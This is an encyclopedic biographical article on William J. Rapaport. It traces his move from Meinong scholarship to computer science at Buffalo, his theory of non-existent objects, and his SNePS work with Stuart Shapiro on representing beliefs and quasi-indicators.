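# William J. Rapaport: from Meinong scholar to Buffalo computer scientist

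## Education, posts and the move from philosophy to computer science

William J. Rapaport is an American philosopher and computer scientist, now an emeritus professor at the University at Buffalo, State University of New York (SUNY). He trained as a philosopher, taught philosophy for most of a decade, and became a student again in the early 1980s to learn artificial intelligence. His main work consists of a theory of objects that do not exist, a way of representing beliefs in a computer, and an argument that a machine could understand language by manipulating symbols.

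Intentionality is the property of thoughts of being about something, whether or not that thing exists. One can think about a golden mountain as easily as about Everest. Syntax is the relations among symbols. Semantics is usually understood as the relations between symbols and what they mean, but Rapaport came to think that this definition leaves something out.

### Mathematics, then philosophy

Rapaport began in mathematics. After a BA at the University of Rochester in 1968, with a minor in philosophy, he spent three years as a graduate student in mathematics at New York University's Courant Institute. During that time he also taught mathematics, first to seventh-graders at a Manhattan junior high school and then, from 1969, as director of the high-school mathematics programme at the Walden School. His curriculum vitae (Rapaport 2018) lists no degree from Courant. His first journal article,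 published in *Mathematics Teacher* in 1974, explains how folding paper can help pupils find the limits of infinite sequences.

By the time it came out, he had been studying philosophy at Indiana University for about three years. He received a master's degree there in 1974 and a PhD in 1976, with a minor in mathematics. His dissertation director was Hector-Neri Castañeda, the Mahlon Powell Professor of Philosophy at Indiana, who died in 1991 at the age of 66. Orilia and Rapaport write that Castañeda deeply influenced analytic philosophy and, in his last years, also tried to close the gap between it and continental philosophy. Castañeda edited the philosophy journal *Noûs*, and Rapaport worked there as his research assistant from September 1972 to August 1975. Rapaport joined the journal's editorial board in 1990 and edited a special issue on cognitive science and artificial intelligence the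 next year.

Rapaport's dissertation, *Intentionality and the Structure of Existence*, deals chiefly with the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong (1853–1920) and his theory that an object of thought can have properties without existing. In 1972, during his Indiana years, Rapaport also devised the grammatical sentence "Buffalo buffalo Buffalo buffalo buffalo buffalo Buffalo buffalo", which means that bison from Buffalo that are bullied by other Buffalo bison also bully Buffalo bison. He came up with it independently, but Dmitri Borgmann had already included a sentence of the same kind in his 1967 book *Beyond Language*.

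In 1976 Rapaport became an assistant professor of philosophy at SUNY's college in Fredonia, in western New York. He taught logic, Greek philosophy, the philosophy of language and mind, and a course in computer programming. Most of his research continued his work on Meinong, but he still used mathematics. In a 1978 talk he discussed Castañeda's deontic logic, the logic of what one ought to do. Joining a statement to a command produces another command. For example, "it is raining" and "go home!" make "if it is raining, go home!". Castañeda's logic has the same feature, with what he called "practitives" in place of commands. Rapaport noticed that this resembles multiplication in a vector space, where a number times a vector is a vector. Vector spaces were too specific for the purpose, so he defined a more general structure, the "dominance algebra". He used it to prove that the part of Castañeda's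 system without quantifiers is sound and complete, meaning that it yields all the formulas it should and no others.

While at Fredonia, Rapaport received the SUNY Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Teaching in 1981 and the *American Philosophical Quarterly* essay prize in 1982 for "Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress". The essay is a reply to a familiar complaint, which he takes from the philosopher Benson Mates, that philosophy makes no progress because its problems cannot be solved. In *Publications*, his annotated list of writings, he argues that a solution is always part of some theory, so anyone who accepts the solution must also accept the theory. In his view, philosophers make progress when they learn what a given solution would commit them to, and mathematics and science progress in the same way.

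### The change of field

Rapaport was already an established philosopher when he changed direction, and by his own account a book review prompted the change. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, a lecture he gave on receiving an award from computing philosophers, Rapaport (2015) recalls reading Douglas Hofstadter's 1980 review of Aaron Sloman's 1978 book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*. Hofstadter quoted Sloman's claim that within a few years it would be fair to charge philosophers who did not know the main developments in AI with professional incompetence, and that teaching the philosophy of mind without AI would be as irresponsible as giving a physics degree without quantum theory. Rapaport worked on the philosophy of mind and seems to have taken this personally. He repeated the story in an interview for *In the Midst of Philosophy* (2025), where he describes himself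 as "greatly influenced" by the book. A few years before the interview, Sloman had written to ask if he could link to one of Rapaport's web pages, and Rapaport used the occasion to thank him.

He spent the academic year 1982–83 on leave from Fredonia, studying and doing research in computer science at Buffalo. He studied under Stuart C. Shapiro, who had built SNePS, the Semantic Network Processing System, a program for storing propositions as a network and reasoning with them. Shapiro also edited the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1987), for which Rapaport wrote the articles on belief systems and on logic. Rapaport's society memberships reflect his change of field. He had belonged to the American Philosophical Association since 1971. In 1983 he joined the main American associations for AI and for computing, along with the Cognitive Science Society, and in 1984 he joined the Association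 for Computational Linguistics.

Rapaport stayed in philosophy at first after his leave. He returned to Fredonia in the autumn of 1983, newly promoted to associate professor, and taught a course in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, which he later described for other teachers in *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Rapaport 1986). Thirty students enrolled. Most were majoring in computer science, about a third had no background in computing, and only a handful had studied any philosophy. He first planned to spend half the semester on working AI programs, to get the students excited, and the other half on Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* as "a sort of antidote". He replaced Dreyfus's book with *Mind Design*, John Haugeland's anthology, which he thought gave a wider and fairer range of views and which includes the most important part of Dreyfus. The programs took longer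 than planned, and the class read less of Haugeland than he had intended. Half of the students chose to learn LISP, the usual programming language of AI, as their term project, using the manuscript of a textbook by Shapiro. Several of them had never programmed before.

The course opened with what Rapaport called an "Artificial IQ" test. Its questions resembled those on ordinary intelligence tests, and each could be answered by some AI program, though no single program could answer them all. He told the students this only after they had taken the test. Two of the questions asked for geometric analogies, which a program by Thomas Evans could solve in the 1960s. Students who had counted such puzzles as a sign of intelligence now had to accept that Evans's program had some or that the puzzles were no sign of it. Another question was based on a program by Patrick Winston that learned what an arch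 is from examples and counterexamples. Rapaport replaced "arch" with the nonsense word "CRDL" so as not to prejudge what, if anything, the program learns. It might learn what an arch really is, or only learn to associate certain symbols with certain diagrams. In a parenthetical remark in his article about teaching, he suggests that making this association may be precisely what learning what an arch is consists of. This is very close to the position on language that he was beginning to defend in print at the same time.

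He reports that enrolments in the philosophy department's courses on logic, mind and knowledge rose afterwards, and that several computer-science students took philosophy as a second major. He gives no figures, and computing was growing fast in those years anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the course.

The same department also produced a textbook, *Logic: A Computer Approach* (1985), which Rapaport wrote with Morton Schagrin and Randall Dipert. It covers the usual topics of a first course in deductive logic using concepts from computer science. It reverses the common use of computers in teaching by giving the student the active role of explaining to the computer what to do. Rapaport calls it one of the first introductory logic books to take a computational approach. Japanese and Italian translations followed within a year.

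By then he had left Fredonia. In 1984 he completed a master's degree in computer science at Buffalo, with a thesis under Shapiro on how a program can represent what people believe about themselves, and joined the department that year as a visiting assistant professor. He had given up an associate professorship in philosophy for a temporary, lower-ranked post in computer science, and he did not become an associate professor again until 1988.

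In an essay on Castañeda's influence on artificial intelligence, written for a 1998 memorial volume, Rapaport dates his move from philosophy to computer science to 1982. He says he became a "professional" computer scientist only in the sense that this was how he earned his living, and that his research in the two fields fitted together so well that he could hardly say where one stopped. He remembers Castañeda telling him at the time that he, too, felt the two subjects were intimately related. Castañeda thought AI was important because it had to fill in the gaps that an abstract philosophical theory can leave, since a program has to run and its author cannot leave anything to be specified later. In his view, philosophy would supply theories for AI to implement, and AI would keep philosophers honest.

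This is a former student's memory of a conversation some years back, and it suits the story he wants to tell, but there is independent support for it. Rapaport says he was "amazed" to find at Buffalo that his "relatively arcane" dissertation on Meinong bore directly on Shapiro's program. His amazement is easy to believe, but the fit was less accidental than it suggests. In the dissertation's 1976 abstract, he had described the work as the first stage of a long project whose chief goal was a theory that could ground a semantics for natural language and an analysis of talk about the mind. In 1979 he won a summer stipend from the National Endowment for the Humanities for "New Foundations for Natural Language Semantics". That goal and his mathematics degree already brought him close to the work of a laboratory that was trying to get a computer to understand English.

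Philosophy also helped computer science, although Castañeda stressed the help that went the other way. One of the first things Rapaport did at Buffalo was to use Castañeda's discovery about pronouns such as "he himself" to fix what he calls a "bug" in a theory that Shapiro had published with Anthony Maida, who had moved to computer science from psychology. Rapaport later had to correct the fix itself, with help from his doctoral student Janyce Wiebe, who had come to computer science from English.

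### Buffalo

Rapaport became a visiting assistant professor of computer science in 1984, an assistant professor in 1986 and an associate professor in 1988. He retired in 2012 as associate professor emeritus, and since 2017 his title has been CSE (Department of Computer Science and Engineering) Eminent Professor Emeritus.

Rapaport continued to draw on philosophy in his computer science work. In his first autumn as a visitor he offered a graduate seminar on how AI systems represent belief and knowledge. According to the seminar announcement, *Belief Systems in Artificial Intelligence* (Rapaport 1984), the computer scientists were to start with Frege, Meinong, Quine, Kaplan and Hintikka before turning to AI. The National Science Foundation soon funded work on the same subject, with a grant of $104,979 for 1985–87 on the logical foundations of belief representation. Rapaport was the principal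 investigator. His research grants at Fredonia had mostly been about $2,000. He was then one of several investigators on a larger project, which received $369,769 for 1987–89 to study how people and computers understand stories.

From 1984 he was associate director of the SNePS research group. Buffalo's philosophy department made him an adjunct professor in 1994, and since 2006 he has had affiliated status both there and in linguistics. He also belonged to the university's Center for Cognitive Science and was its interim director in 1989–90 and acting director in 1996–97. He supervised six doctoral dissertations in computer science, the first by Wiebe in 1990.

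One of the six, Robin Hill, interviewed him for the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2018). He said little there about why he changed fields, but he did describe how he later combined them. When he created a course on the philosophy of computer science, in about 2005, he did not know what the subject was and could find nothing about it, so he organised the course around a list of questions, beginning with what computer science is. The course grew into the textbook *Philosophy of Computer Science*, which he finished in retirement and published in 2023.

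### Offices and later honours

Most of the offices Rapaport held involved both philosophy and computer science. He was the first elected president of the Society for Machines and Mentality, from 1991 to 1993. He became book review editor of the journal *Minds and Machines* in 1990 and was review editor until 1998. He also served two terms on the American Philosophical Association's committee on the use of computers in philosophy. Indiana's philosophy department named him a distinguished alumnus in 1990, and his lecture for the occasion was about predication, fiction and knowledge representation.

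Rapaport received his two most prominent awards, the Covey Award and the Barwise Prize, in 2015, three years after he retired. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy gives the Covey Award to senior scholars with a substantial record of innovative research in computing and philosophy, broadly conceived. John Searle had won it earlier, and by 2015 Rapaport had been trying for about thirty years to refute Searle's best-known argument against thinking machines. The American Philosophical Association's committee on philosophy and computers gives the Barwise Prize to an association member for significant and sustained contributions to the areas where the two subjects overlap.

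Rapaport has continued to write in retirement. In January 2025 he listed a new paper, under submission, on large language models and the Turing test, and a draft of his half of a debate book. In the book, he argues that AI can match human intelligence, and the logician Selmer Bringsjord is to argue that it cannot.

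## A theory of objects that do not exist

"The golden mountain is golden" seems true and "The golden mountain is in Asia" seems false, although there is no golden mountain. Similarly, if an architect designs a house that nobody builds, it is true that the house does not exist, but a true statement about the house seems to require that there be a house. From his dissertation until the mid-1980s, Rapaport worked on a theory in which such sentences are about the object that a person who understands them is thinking of.

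The usual treatment, which goes back to Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine, is to rewrite the sentence. "The golden mountain is golden" becomes "Exactly one thing is a golden mountain, and it is golden". This removes the phrase "the golden mountain", and the new sentence is false. In "How to Make the World Fit Our Language" (1981), Rapaport calls this a reform of syntax and proposes to expand the semantics instead. In a natural language, the function from noun phrases to the things they stand for is partial, because some phrases stand for nothing. Rapaport keeps the grammar unchanged and adds things until every noun phrase stands for one.

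### Why not rewrite the sentences?

Rapaport (1976), in *Intentionality and the Structure of Existence*, gives several reasons for leaving the sentences as they are. Russell's rewriting makes "Gandalf is a wizard" false, so anyone who proposes it must explain why ordinary speakers are wrong to count the sentence true. Mathematicians had good reason to give up some of their intuitions about sets, which led to contradictions, but he argues that the intuition about Gandalf leads only to more objects. Treating the sentence as short for "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Gandalf is a wizard" would keep it true, but the same approach does not work for questions. Someone who asks "Who is Pegasus?" need not mean "In the Greek myth, who is Pegasus?", because asking that requires already knowing a good part of the answer.

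Rapaport thought arguments from isolated sentences were fairly weak, and he relied more on what thinking is like. Suppose someone thinks that the person in the next room is happy. If the room is empty, the thought can only have a non-existent object. If somebody is there, the thinker notices no difference. Adapting an argument of Russell's, Rapaport concludes that the thought has the same kind of object in both cases, and that the actual person in the room is distinct from that object. This is open to doubt, since two experiences can feel alike and still have different kinds of object, just as a forged banknote can look like a real one.

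He also has an argument that does not depend on how thinking feels. He reasons that an actual thing has infinitely many properties and no mind takes them all in at once, so what a person has in mind must be something with only some of them. A critic could reply that one can think of a thing without thinking of everything about it. But the argument explains why he wants a separate object of thought even for something that exists, such as Everest.

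### Two ways of having a property

The theory appears in the dissertation and again in a 1978 paper in *Noûs*, "Meinongian Theories and a Russellian Paradox". Rapaport distinguishes actual objects, such as Everest or a gold ring, from Meinongian objects, which are the objects of thought. He writes a Meinongian object as a list of properties in angle brackets, so the golden mountain is ⟨golden, mountain⟩.

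The word "golden" means the same when people use it of the Queen's ring and of the golden mountain in a fairy tale. One can teach the word to a child using the ring, or describe the ring to a child who knows only fairy tales by comparing it to the mountain. But a mountain that does not exist cannot be gold in the way that a ring is. Rapaport concludes that the two objects have the property in different ways, and these are the two modes of predication. The ring exemplifies being golden, as actual things do, while the mountain has being golden as a constituent, meaning that the property is part of what makes it that object of thought.

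He illustrates them with a scale model of a train. Someone can point at the model and truly say both "It weighs four pounds" and "It weighs four tons". The model exemplifies the first weight and represents the second, which the real train exemplifies.

Existence then becomes a relation between the two sorts of object. Write "F c o" for "F is a constituent of o" and "a ex F" for "a exemplifies F". The definition is:

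*o* exists if and only if there is an actual object *a* such that, for every property F, if F c *o*, then *a* ex F.

Rapaport calls *a* a "Sein-correlate" of *o*, after Meinong's German word for being. He compares a Meinongian object to the blueprint of a house, from which builders may put up one house, several, or none.

A sentence of the form "x is F" can be true in two ways, either because F is a constituent of x or because some correlate of x exemplifies F. "The golden mountain is golden" is true in the first way. "The tallest mountain is in Asia" is true in the second, because its correlate, Everest, exemplifies being in Asia, although being in Asia is not part of the idea of a tallest mountain. "The golden mountain is in Asia" is true in neither way.

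The round square is ⟨round, square⟩. If something exemplified both properties, there would be a contradiction, but nothing does, so the round square does not exist. Being non-round follows from being square, but it is not a constituent of the round square, because an object's constituents do not automatically include whatever follows from them. Rapaport (1979), in *An Adverbial Meinongian Theory*, admits that many philosophers find this repugnant, but he keeps it because it helps with puzzles about identity, such as how someone can think of the Morning Star without thinking of the Evening Star when both are Venus.

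Russell's sharper objection to Meinong was that if the round square is round, then the existent round square is existent, and so it exists. Meinong answered that it is existent but does not exist. Russell saw a contradiction because he took being existent and existing to be the same. In Rapaport's version, being existent is one of the object's three constituents, but whether the object exists depends on whether it has a correlate, and it has none. He compares the object to a map of a mythical country with a note in the legend that the country exists.

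### Guises, and two kinds of property

Rapaport adopted two modes of predication partly because Castañeda already had them. Castañeda called objects of thought "guises". A guise is roughly a thing under a description, so the Morning Star and the Evening Star are two guises. Rapaport set out the theory in his entry for the Dictionary of Modern American Philosophers, *Castañeda, Hector-Neri (1924–1991)*. A guise has the properties in its description "internally". The Morning Star is the Evening Star because the two guises are "consubstantiated", Castañeda's term for guises that belong to one real thing. A guise exists if it is consubstantiated with some guise. The existing round square has existence internally but is consubstantiated with nothing.

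Castañeda takes a physical object to be a cluster of guises, whereas Rapaport holds that a Meinongian object is no more a part of a physical object than a blueprint is part of a house. The theories also disagree about descriptions that fit several things. If there are three circles on a sheet of paper, Rapaport's ⟨circle⟩ exists because it has three correlates, but Castañeda's guise does not exist because it would need exactly one. Rapaport sees this as a problem for his own theory, since an object that exists in three places behaves more like a property than an individual. He answers that there is still only one Meinongian object, made to exist three times over, but says he is not sure this is satisfactory.

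The philosopher Terence Parsons rebuilt Meinong's theory differently, with one mode of predication and two kinds of property. An object's "nuclear" properties, such as being blue, make it the object it is, while its "extranuclear" properties, such as being possible or incomplete, do not. As Mari and Paolini Paoletti point out in *Meinong Strikes Again* (2013), Meinong's pupil Ernst Mally had suggested both approaches.

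Rapaport's main objection in the dissertation is that some properties seem to be both nuclear and extranuclear. Being thought about by Russell looks extranuclear, since Russell's thinking about the round square does not turn it into a different object. But in the description "the round square thought about by Russell", the same property helps determine which object is meant. Rapaport needs only one property for both cases, because the round square exemplifies it, while the round square thought about by Russell has it as a constituent.

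In his 1984 review of Richard Routley's book *Exploring Meinong's Jungle and Beyond*, Rapaport found a similar fault in Routley's distinction between "characterizing" properties and the rest. By Routley's rules, being red and being non-red are both characterizing, and so is any compound of characterizing properties, so being both red and non-red is characterizing. But nothing that is both can exist, and Routley also rules that a property which implies non-existence is not characterizing.

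In "To Be and Not To Be" (1985), Rapaport argues more generally that Parsons's theory does not fit the way people ordinarily speak and think. He also rejects its treatment of fiction because he holds that no existing thing appears in a work of fiction. On this view, the London of the Sherlock Holmes stories is a Meinongian object, not the city itself.

A defender of Parsons can answer the example about Russell as Meinong answered Russell himself, by splitting being thought about into two properties, a full-strength extranuclear one and a "watered-down" nuclear one. One phrase then names two properties, which the example of the child and the ring was supposed to make implausible. But Rapaport's theory has a similar drawback, since he finds two senses of "is" that speakers do not notice. He admitted in 1976 that the case for constituency was weak, because it rests on the supposed truth of sentences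 like "The golden mountain is golden". Dale Jacquette later took Parsons's side in *Meinongian Logic* (1996), claiming that the distinction between kinds of property is more basic and that only it frees Meinong's theory from certain paradoxes.

### Clark's paradox

Before Rapaport submitted his dissertation, Romane Clark, a member of his committee, pointed out in conversation that Rapaport's own version of the theory contained a paradox. Rapaport reports it in the last chapter, with apologies to Frege, who had learned of Russell's paradox while his own book was in press.

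The paradox arises because Meinongian objects are themselves things in the world, so they exemplify properties as well as having constituents. The round square, for example, exemplifies having been thought about by Meinong. A Meinongian object often does not exemplify its own constituents. The object ⟨red⟩ has being red as a constituent, but it is not red, because it is an object of thought. Let N be the property of having some constituent that one does not exemplify. Then ⟨red⟩ exemplifies N.

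Now take ⟨N⟩, the object whose only constituent is N, and ask whether it exemplifies N.

1. Suppose that it does. Then it has a constituent that it does not exemplify. Its only constituent is N, so it does not exemplify N.
2. Suppose that it does not. Then it has no constituent that it fails to exemplify. N is a constituent, so it exemplifies N.

Each supposition leads to its opposite, so the theory is inconsistent. This also weakens the earlier comparison with sets. Rapaport had defended his extra objects by arguing that the intuitions behind them, unlike those about sets, did not lead to contradiction.

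He could not deny that there is such an object as ⟨N⟩, because he held that people can think of anything, and stating the paradox requires thinking of ⟨N⟩. He considered two repairs. One was to deny that there are complex properties, so that N is not a property, but he found it hard to believe that there is no such property as being F or G. The other was to deny that Meinongian objects are actual, in which case they would exemplify no properties. But then it is unclear what they are, or how it can be true of the round square that Meinong thought about it.

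He also applied the paradox to rival theories to see whether they shared the problem. Parsons's system avoided it, but Rapaport thought this was mainly because Parsons defined having an extranuclear property as belonging to a certain set. On a more intuitive account, he thought, the contradiction would return. In Castañeda's theory, the worst result was that the corresponding guise does not exist.

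Doing without objects of thought does not avoid the contradiction either. In 1979 Rapaport tried an "adverbial" version, in which to think of Plato is to think in a certain manner, "Plato-ly". A manner of thinking represents some properties to the thinker, such as being a flying horse, and an act of thinking in that manner has properties of its own, such as lasting one second. The contradiction returns with a thought that represents only the property of representing a property it does not itself have. Clark and the journal's referee both noticed a likeness to Grelling's paradox, which concerns whether a word meaning "does not describe itself" describes itself. Rapaport suspected that Frege's theory of sense and reference had the same problem, and he asked for a general solution.

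Rapaport answered in "Meinong, Defective Objects, and (Psycho-)Logical Paradox" (1983). Late in life, Meinong had tried to deal with the Liar ("This sentence is false"), Russell's paradox and Mally's puzzle about thoughts that present themselves by treating the objects involved as "defective". Rapaport thinks this approach anticipates later work by Hans Herzberger and Saul Kripke, but that it fails. He finds a better technique implicit in Meinong's discussion and adapts it to resolve Clark's paradox. He concedes that one family of paradoxes remains, which he calls "unavoidable and relatively harmless". He had offered his theory as more coherent than Meinong's, but the concession is perhaps natural for a theory meant to cover whatever people can think of, including paradoxes.

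Edward Zalta, the best-known later defender of two modes of predication, did not settle for this. He came across the idea while doing research for a course with Parsons, partly through Rapaport's 1978 paper, which he took to be an attempt to reconstruct Mally. Zalta traces his theory to Meinong and Mally and bases it on two kinds of predication, but in his theory not every condition that mentions both kinds defines a property. There is therefore no property N, and the derivation cannot start. This is a narrower form of the first repair Rapaport considered in 1976, and it keeps most complex properties.

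In a 1985/86 paper, Rapaport kept his Meinongian objects and assigned them to what he called "epistemological ontology", the study of the entities that make thinking possible. By then he was also using them as the meanings of the nodes in Shapiro's network.

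## Representing belief in a computer: the work with Stuart Shapiro

Someone who says "John believes that he himself is rich" is reporting a thought that John would express as "I am rich". "John believes that John is rich" is a different report, since John may have forgotten that he is John. Castañeda called words like "he himself" quasi-indicators. Speakers use them to represent another person's "I", "here" or "now". He marked them with an asterisk, as in "John believes that he* is rich".

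In his master's thesis, *Belief Representation and Quasi-Indicators* (1984), Rapaport imagines that John has just become editor of the magazine *Byte* but has not heard the news. John believes that the editor of *Byte* is rich, because the salary is well known. He also believes that he* is not rich, because he has lost a lot of money on the stock market. A program that had a record of John's appointment and freely swapped one description of him for another would wrongly conclude that John believes that he* is rich.

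The pronoun also matters for explaining what people do. Suppose Mary is the only woman in Muir Woods and a tree is about to fall on her. If she believes only that a tree is about to fall on the only woman in Muir Woods, she will probably stay where she is. She will jump aside if she also believes that she* is that woman.

Rapaport reviewed the existing AI work on belief and found no system that dealt with this. Kurt Konolige, for example, argued that anyone who believes something can consult his own beliefs and find that he* believes it. But Konolige's formula has the believer's name where the pronoun should be, so John would have to believe that John believes it, even if he had amnesia. Roger Schank likewise analyzed "John promised to give Mary a book" as a promise that John would give her one. Rapaport did not think either mistake was fatal to the theory it appeared in.

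### SNePS and Cassie

SNePS stores information as a network of nodes joined by labelled arrows. People wrote its grammar and rules by hand. It belongs to the history of AI, because language systems in 2026 are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text.

Its main feature is that a whole proposition has a node of its own. To store "John is rich", the program creates a node for a person, B1, and two nodes for propositions:

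- M1: B1's name is "John".
- M2: B1 is rich.

Arrows run from M2 to B1 and to a node for being rich. Since M2 is itself a node, other propositions can be about it. To represent Lucy's belief that John is rich, the program adds a node for Lucy and a third proposition, that she believes M2. It can repeat this step for "Bill believes that Stu believes that Hector is philosophical". The program marks the propositions it treats as true, so it can store Lucy's belief without treating M2 as true.

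In *SNePS Considered as a Fully Intensional Propositional Semantic Network* (1986), Shapiro and Rapaport treat the network as the mind of a single agent. In 1987 they named this agent Cassie, for "Cognitive Agent of the SNePS System—an Intelligent Entity". They use "Cassie's beliefs" to mean the marked propositions. A user types sentences in a limited range of English, and the program turns them into parts of the network and answers in English.

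Reports of belief are often ambiguous. "Columbus believed that Castro's island was India" is true if the speaker uses "Castro's island" to pick out Cuba for the listener, but false if the phrase is meant to show how Columbus thought of the place. Philosophers call the first kind of report *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said). In the SNePS representation of the *de re* report, only Cassie thinks of the place as Castro's island. For the *de dicto* report, the network also includes the proposition that Columbus believes this description of it.

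The "bug" that Rapaport set out to fix was in Maida and Shapiro (1982), whose network for "John believes that he* is rich" was the same as their network for "John believes that John is rich". A program that had stored one sentence would therefore produce it when a user asked about the other. Rapaport kept them apart by giving John a separate idea of himself, B3:

- B1's name is "John".
- B1 believes that B3 is rich.
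- B1 believes that B3 is me.

The last proposition used a special arrow labeled "ego". Rapaport and Shapiro presented a short version of this work, *Quasi-Indexical Reference in Propositional Semantic Networks*, at a 1984 conference. The full version appeared in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1986. It used one technique for all the kinds of report mentioned so far, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.

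### Restoring the rule about knowledge

Nobody can know something false, so "A knows that P" implies P. A program needs this rule because a reliable source may tell it that John knows a fact the program has not recorded. But Castañeda had noticed in 1966 that the rule fails when P contains a quasi-indicator. For example, the rule derives "he* is rich" from "John knows that he* is rich". The conclusion should be "John is rich", because "he*" doesn't refer to anyone outside the report of John's knowledge.

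Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe (1997), in *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports*, found that the network from the thesis made matters worse. If John knows that he* is rich, the network contains two things that John knows, and the rule applies to both:

1. John knows that B3 is rich, so B3 is rich.
2. John knows that B3 is me, so B3 is me.

When John thinks "me", he means John, but the second conclusion is one of Cassie's own beliefs, so "me" there means Cassie. In a test run, the user typed in the rule, then "You are poor", then "John knows that he is rich". The program replied "I understand that I am rich".

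A special rule for "he himself" would not have helped, because the general rule would still have applied and produced the wrong conclusion as well. Rapaport and colleagues changed the network instead, and dropped John's separate idea of himself:

- B1's name is "John".
- B1 knows that B1 is rich.

The general rule now gives "B1 is rich", and B1 is John. With the same three sentences as before, the program replied that John is rich. One rule therefore covers every case, and a single node represents both what John knows and what Cassie comes to believe.

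Rapaport had rejected this network in 1984 because he thought it could equally well mean "John believes that John is rich". The 1997 paper attributes that ambiguity to a shortcut in Maida and Shapiro's work, which left out the proposition giving the person's name. Once the name has its own proposition, John can have a belief about B1 without thinking of B1 as "John". To store "John believes that John is rich", Cassie needs another node, B4, and must represent John as believing that B4's name is "John" and that B4 is rich.

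The "ego" arrow had also allowed Cassie to have beliefs about itself, so Rapaport and colleagues replaced it with a pointer, outside the network, that marks one node as Cassie's own. The program uses the word "I" for that node. They took the idea from a pointer for "now", which their research group moved forward as the events of a story passed.

Yorick Wilks, Afzal Ballim and Eric Dietrich objected in 1989 that quasi-indicators were a problem of English usage, not of representation. The 1997 paper partly meets their objection by no longer giving the pronoun its own node, and it calls the meaning of the old "ego" arrow "incoherent". But it maintains that the network must still capture what the pronoun adds to the sentence. It also points out that some languages, such as Tuburi, have separate pronouns for this purpose, which makes the distinction harder to dismiss as a quirk of English.

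The simpler network has the drawback that it also fits "John believes of himself that he is rich", a weaker claim that would be true if John believed that the editor of *Byte* was rich, even if he thought that he* was poor. Rapaport and colleagues answer that the right network depends on how Cassie heard about the belief. If Oscar says "I am rich", Cassie can use a single node for Oscar and for the person he believes to be rich. If someone else says that Oscar believes this of a man who is in fact Oscar, Cassie should use two nodes and record separately that both represent the same man. This is reasonable, but it leaves much of the difficulty to the part of the program that interprets English. The paper avoids that difficulty by giving each kind of report its own fixed wording, which ordinary speakers do not use consistently.

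### Why the nodes stand for objects of thought

In Shapiro and Rapaport's semantics, every node stands for an object of thought, of the kind Rapaport had taken from Meinong, and none stands for a thing in the world, so B1 does not stand for John himself.

One reason is the puzzle of the Morning Star and the Evening Star. If someone believes that only one of them is a planet, a program that used one node for Venus would have to record them as believing a contradiction. A program that talks to people must also be able to represent unicorns and false propositions, since people think about both. Rapaport adds, in what he calls a Kantian spirit, that a program could deal only with objects of thought in any case, because everything in its network is part of its own mind.

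As a result, SNePS never treats two nodes as equal by default. If Cassie learns something about the Morning Star, it does not follow that the same is true of the Evening Star. That inference requires a proposition in the network that they are the same thing, and a rule that allows the step from one to the other. Most logics allow such steps freely and then have to block them in reports of belief.

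Shapiro and Rapaport also wanted to avoid possible worlds, a common tool in the logic of belief. In the simplest possible-worlds theories, a person believes a proposition exactly when it is true in every world that fits their beliefs. Anyone who believes one proposition then believes every logically equivalent proposition, however hard the equivalence is to see. Rapaport's thesis rules this out for an ordinary believer.

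These are good reasons for giving separate ideas separate nodes, but it is less clear that they require Meinong's theory. Frege, for instance, could say that "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" express different senses, and the nodes could stand for those senses. In 1984 Rapaport wrote that any of the full theories he had discussed "would no doubt suffice", and that he preferred Meinong's because it was based on psychology. A year later he argued that only a Meinongian semantics was appropriate for a network like SNePS, and he still held that view in *Meinongian Semantics and Artificial Intelligence* (Rapaport 2013). The change may be smaller than it looks, because by then he was using "Meinongian" to mean "fully intensional", that is, representing things only as an agent thinks of them.

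The computer scientist John Barnden objected to the theory. Shapiro and Rapaport replied in a 1988 report, which they later worked into the chapter "Models and Minds" (1991). The chapter discusses how many items a network needs for a believer or a proposition. Cassie may treat John both as someone who has beliefs and as someone other people have beliefs about. A man can believe things, but it sounds odd to say that an object of thought can, so Cassie may seem to need one item for the man and another for the idea of him. The same difficulty arises for a proposition that Cassie believes and also thinks of as something John believes.

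Shapiro and Rapaport answer that the items in such a network represent only objects of thought. The John who has beliefs is John as Cassie thinks of him, and the network needs no item for the man himself. In his thesis, Rapaport had already criticised a system of Barnden's for letting some items stand for actual things. The reply is consistent, but it does not explain what makes Cassie's John an idea of the actual John. Robin Hill wrote her 1994 dissertation under Rapaport on the semantics of such belief networks.

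### How readers follow a story

Some of the evidence in the 1997 paper comes from fiction. In Ruth Franchere's novel *Hannah Herself*, Hannah winces as she hears some things crash to a railway platform. The next sentence, which begins "The lovely little mirror that she had brought for Ellen", reports Hannah's own thought without the words "Hannah thought that". The "she" is a quasi-indicator, standing for the "I" that Hannah would have used, and a reader has to work out whose thought it belongs to.

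In the project on stories, which the National Science Foundation funded from 1987 to 1989, Rapaport and his colleagues studied how readers do this. They divided the work by discipline. Linguists, literary scholars and geographers developed theories about the language of stories and the places in them. Psychologists tested those theories on readers, and the computer scientists used the results to build a program that would read a story and answer questions about it. The group also studied how children learn to tell a story from someone else's point of view.

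The project's unifying idea was the "deictic centre", a reader's running sense of where and when the story is happening and whose point of view it is told from. The group hypothesised that readers must build this centre and keep updating it to understand a story. In SNePS, the "now" pointer tracked the time part of this centre. When a flashback began, the program saved the current "now" and returned to it afterwards.

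The main computing result was Janyce Wiebe's work on point of view. In 1988 she and Rapaport published a procedure for recognising a character's thoughts and perceptions in third-person stories. The program then interprets descriptions in those passages according to the character's beliefs, which may differ from the reader's. Wiebe's dissertation was on the same subject.

Stories also led Wiebe and Rapaport to revise their account of belief reports. A single report gives Cassie one belief to store, but in a story one report follows another, and the beliefs Cassie builds up are no longer clearly *de re* or *de dicto*. In 1986 they concluded that the distinction applies to a report on a particular occasion, not to the way a belief is stored, and depends on whether the listener interprets the report from the believer's point of view or the listener's own.

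Rapaport used the same network to represent fictional objects, an older interest of his. A "story operator" let Cassie believe that something is true in a story without believing that it is true. Other rules let some propositions move from Cassie's other beliefs into the story, and from the story into those beliefs. Readers need both because novelists rely on facts they do not state, and people learn some facts about the world from novels.

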